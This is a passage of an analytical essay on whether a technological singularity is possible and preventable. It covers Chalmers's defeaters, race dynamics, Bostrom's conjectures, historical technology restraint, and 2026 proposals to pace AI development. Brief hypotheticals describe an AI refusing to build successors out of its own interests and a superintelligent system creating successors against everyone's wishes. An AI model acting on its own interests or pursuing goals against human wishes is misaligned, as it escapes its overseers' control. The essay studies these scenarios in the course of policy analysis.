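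Their model assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. This is reasonable for the first few thousand copies of a researcher, because they can work on different questions. They don't have to improve accuracy on the same question, where language models usually need exponentially more computing power for each equal step. The assumption is more doubtful for millions of copies, which may have many of the same ideas.

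Thorstad objects to the move to a weaker hypothesis. In an October 2025 recording for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he called such versions "an entirely different claim" and said their defenders were backing away from what people had originally said. He pointed to a 2012 anthology whose editors made accelerating growth part of the definition. His objection is partly fair, since anyone who defends the weak version shouldn't claim to have rescued the strong one. But Chalmers's argument requires only that gains stay in proportion, and Thorstad acknowledges in his own paper that some writers model an intelligence explosion with ordinary exponential growth.

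### After the AI results of 2026

The weak hypothesis looks much more plausible than it did when Thorstad wrote. AI systems now contribute to AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has helped speed up progress there. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements of recent systems. One found a proof about the equations of fluid motion, another produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and a third helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

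These results also weaken Thorstad's claim that huge inputs produce only modest gains. A system that improves steadily on a benchmark can become able to do work it couldn't do before, and its practical value then rises suddenly. But companies used far more computing power to get these results, so they don't show that improvement now takes fewer resources. Most of the examples also come from mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence about tasks with no quick test, where Genewein and colleagues expect self-improvement to have trouble.

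Defenders of the strong hypothesis have not yet met Thorstad's main demand. One doubling in pace at one company is a small part of the growth needed to take machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson can cite better evidence that such a process could begin, but nobody has observed it continuing through many rounds in which machines do most of the work.

The other routes have gained less. AI can help geneticists find useful variants and help neuroscientists trace neurons, but it hasn't shortened childhood or given people larger families. For those routes, Thorstad's case is about as strong as it was before 2026, though AI could weaken it by removing the bottlenecks.

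## Could people prevent a singularity, and would that last?

Even if a singularity is technically possible by at least one route, it won't happen unless people, or the machines they build, keep developing the technology until it does. They might be unable to continue or might choose to stop.

### Disasters, shortages and changes of mind

Chalmers derives his list of defeaters (obstacles to a singularity) from the principle that anyone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if people can create a more intelligent system but never do, either their circumstances or their motivation must explain it. Unfavourable circumstances include disasters and scarce resources, and motivational defeaters include a lack of interest and active prevention.

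A critic on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that the phrase "absent defeaters" covers anything that may get in the way. That is mostly unfair, because a defeater has to leave the capacity intact. The complaint is fairer for scarce resources. If the world can't generate enough electricity to run a more capable AI, one could say either that circumstances stopped people from building it or that they never had the capacity. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurry but thinks little depends on it.

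His examples of disasters are a world war, a nanotechnology accident and a catastrophe that AI systems cause along the way. To prevent a singularity permanently, a disaster would have to leave nobody able to try again. He is less worried about scarce resources, because he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI systems more intelligent than people, and those systems could probably find more ways to exploit energy.

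People or machines might lack the motivation to bring about a singularity. Most people might turn against the project as it neared completion, or governments might stop it by law, financial pressure or military force. An AI system might also refuse to create successors, either because engineers designed it not to want to or because it realised that a successor would be against its own interests. The process could therefore stop even after machines had overtaken people.

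Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents a singularity, it will most likely be a motivational defeater, such as a decision to stop development. He finds it far from obvious, though, that there will be any such defeaters. He gives no separate argument for this ranking, but it fits the rest of his discussion. Resources look ample, and only an extreme disaster would be severe enough to prevent one, whereas people can decide to stop at any time. They can also change their minds, and Chalmers doubts that active prevention would work indefinitely.

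Chalmers also describes a compromise, a "cautious intelligence explosion". Engineers would give each generation of AI a strong aversion to creating the next one. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to continue. He calls this very far from foolproof, but thinks it might slow the process considerably.

### One determined system

Someone who thinks a singularity is inevitable could reply that if just one AI system is more intelligent than people and greatly values creating still more intelligent systems, it will create them whatever everyone else wants. Chalmers accepts that this may well be right if that system is the first to surpass people. If other such systems already exist, they may be able to control it and stop it. The outcome then depends on which system comes first and what it values, which is hard to predict.

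The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to build the right system first. His "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than people and designed to stop anyone from building another such system until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, someone would probably have built an ordinary system one level more intelligent. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could still get ahead of it.

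The physicist Frank Tipler made a much stronger claim, that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He argued that a universe that expanded forever would contradict quantum mechanics, so ours must eventually collapse. The collapse would have to follow a course that only intelligent beings could bring about, and carbon-based life couldn't survive so close to the end, so he concluded that artificial intelligence must exist by then. Chalmers expects most physicists to dispute several of these steps. He adds that Tipler hasn't shown that the AI would need to be more intelligent than people, so the argument wouldn't establish a singularity even if the physics were right.

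### Does competition force everyone to continue?

Most people who call a singularity inevitable appeal to competition, not physics. Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because he thought a ban would only let someone else get there first. Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the United States might try to prevent smarter-than-human AI because of the risks. The consensus was that the country would not, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build such AI first.

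An example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to start an intelligence explosion. Each values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, and neither going ahead at 0. A disaster counts as −100 for both. If p is the chance of disaster, a government that goes ahead alone can expect 10 × (1 − p) − 100p, which is above zero only if p is less than 1/11, or about 9%.

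If both governments put the risk of disaster below 9%, each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If they put it above 9%, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But a government that expects its rival to go ahead will still join the race, since it may as well try to win if the risk is the same with one competitor as with two.

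Vinge's argument therefore fails if governments are frightened enough and can check on one another. Without a way to check, fear alone doesn't help.

Companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the top American developers are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than a year. If the leading company stopped on its own, its rivals would probably catch up within months, while Chinese developers might need a year to catch up if all the American companies stopped.

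### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom gave a more general argument that doesn't depend on rivalry. In his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, he proposed the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually gain every important basic capability technology could give them unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Funding decisions may change the order in which these capabilities arrive, but not which ones people end up with. If superintelligence is one of them, people will get it unless research stops.

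The conjecture does not specify how fast progress must be. A civilisation that reached superintelligence after ten thousand years of slow improvement would fit it without ever going through a singularity. Its condition also allows for a worldwide collapse, or for a society that gives up research altogether.

Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. It would be false if research continued in general but people permanently left one feasible technology undeveloped. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence propose doing this, so citing the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute.

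A ban on AI research would also leave other routes open. However, limits on large computers would hold back brain emulation as well as AI. Biological enhancement doesn't need such computers, but human generations are long, so governments would have decades to notice and respond. It is hard to imagine a ban on civilisation's growth, though a shrinking population already works against it. The remaining routes therefore make a singularity harder to prevent forever, but they leave people much more time to react than AI does.

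### Technologies that people have held back

The strongest evidence against technological inevitability comes from technologies that people could have developed but mostly chose not to. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, lists many examples, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year.

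Human cloning has been a plausible project since 1996, when Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and many countries forbid the attempt. But cloning is a weak test of Vinge's argument because it offers little advantage. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, a clone takes as long to grow up as any other child, and a country without clones doesn't fall behind.

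Editing embryos is a better test of the claim that any competitive advantage compels development. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This is a counterexample to the claim, but the advantage is decades away, while a company with a better AI model can sell it within weeks.

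The two cases also differ in how much harm one violation does. Three edited children were born after He Jiankui broke the rules on embryo editing, but the restraint survived because their births didn't make further violations easier to hide or harder to stop. If someone broke a ban on superintelligence, it might be impossible to enforce the ban afterwards.

Weapons are a closer comparison in military value. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Unlike nuclear agreements, the treaty had no inspections. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. That is an impressive record, but a singularity might need only one country to go ahead.

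The most encouraging precedent for a temporary pause comes from genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. Like many AI researchers today, the biologists were warning about their own field. But they wanted the pause to give them time to make the work safe, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin from genetically engineered bacteria.

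### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar appeal in *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because those tools don't exist yet. They didn't call for an immediate pause.

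The signatories also wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People inside the race describe it much as Vinge did, but they conclude that competitors could agree to slow down together.

Amodei proposed a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so others could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the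 danger, because researchers can now learn a great deal by studying current models.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea within a day. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version in November as an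 experiment.

These measures buy little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

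The same group estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and researchers could keep finding better methods for the next run.

Waiting periods have a limited effect for a similar reason. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. If they have to wait 60 days to use it, they still do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose ten days. The loss is greater when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's figures come from the same model, so this result does not independently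 support them.

A compulsory wait would also set a minimum generation time for the feedback loop. If everyone observed it, Ord's theorem would rule out a finite-time singularity, but a technological singularity would still be possible. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models take AI to a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks people need to stop the car rather than slow down a little.

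Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can make it safe. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as needed to keep the lead.

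Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the American lead over China might provide much of that time. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, a slowdown needs China's agreement. Both want to delay the most dangerous systems until people can build them safely, rather than ban them permanently. Even if they fully succeeded, that might change only when a singularity happens and how well prepared people are for it.

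In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But he insisted that American laboratories needed to stay ahead, and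 the US government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips that same week. The two presidents also differed on global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

None of these agreements commits either country to slow its AI research. They could still help with a later agreement that did, since each government would need a way to raise its suspicions with the other before deciding to race.

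### Would it happen eventually?

Even a successful ban might only postpone a singularity. If there is some chance every year that the ban will fail, the argument goes, it must fail sooner or later. If that chance is always 1%, the chance of avoiding a singularity is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, over a century and about 0.004% over a millennium.

The argument works only if the yearly chance stays high enough. The table compares three cases that all start at 1%.

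| Yearly chance of a singularity | None within 100 years | None within 1,000 years | None within 10,000 years | None ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Falls slowly, to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Falls by a fiftieth of its value every year | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

In the middle row, the chance in year n is 1/(99 + n). It falls towards zero, but so slowly that the yearly chances add up to infinity, so a singularity is certain to happen eventually. In the bottom row, the yearly chances add up to only a half, which leaves a 61% chance that a singularity never happens. Whether infinitely many generations of self-improvement fit into a finite time also depends on whether an infinite series has a finite sum.

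The yearly chance might fall if the ban became a taboo, inspectors got better at detecting violations, or researchers with the relevant skills retired without training successors. It might rise if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload kept falling fourfold a year, because a wealthy individual could soon afford a project that only a few companies can afford today. A ban would slow this trend only if it also covered research on more efficient software, much of which people can do on ordinary computers.

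Past restraint is too recent to show which case is realistic. In the roughly thirty years since Dolly the sheep was cloned, people have refrained from cloning a human. If the yearly chance of a first human clone were 2%, there would be a 55% chance of getting through thirty years without one, but only about a 0.2% chance of getting through three hundred.

### Extinction, collapse or a plateau

The argument from enough time also assumes that people will still be around to try. Suppose the yearly chance of a singularity stays at 1%, but there is also a 0.5% chance each year that humanity dies out first. One or the other will happen eventually, and in a third of cases it will be extinction. A singularity would then be likely but not inevitable, even though its yearly chance never falls.

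In his 2009 essay, Bostrom described four broad futures: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition, in which, for example, many people have mental abilities far beyond today's human maximum. A posthuman future needn't begin with a singularity, because people could reach it gradually.

In the repeated-collapse scenario, civilisation keeps falling and recovering without ever getting much further than it has now. Bostrom doubted that this could last, because each collapse would have to be severe enough to stop progress but mild enough to allow a recovery. If every cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction and a 10% chance of advancing to a higher level, the chance of the pattern surviving 20 cycles would be about 1%.

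A plateau could occur because progress runs out or because people decide to stop. Bostrom thought that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity was to stay within its present range. A deliberate plateau would require every country, including those that don't exist yet, to keep to the decision indefinitely. A permanent world government might enforce it, but it would need extensive surveillance powers and would have to remain committed to the ban through every change of leadership. People could instead hand enforcement to something like Goertzel's AI Nanny, but they would first have to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, which many versions of the ban would forbid.
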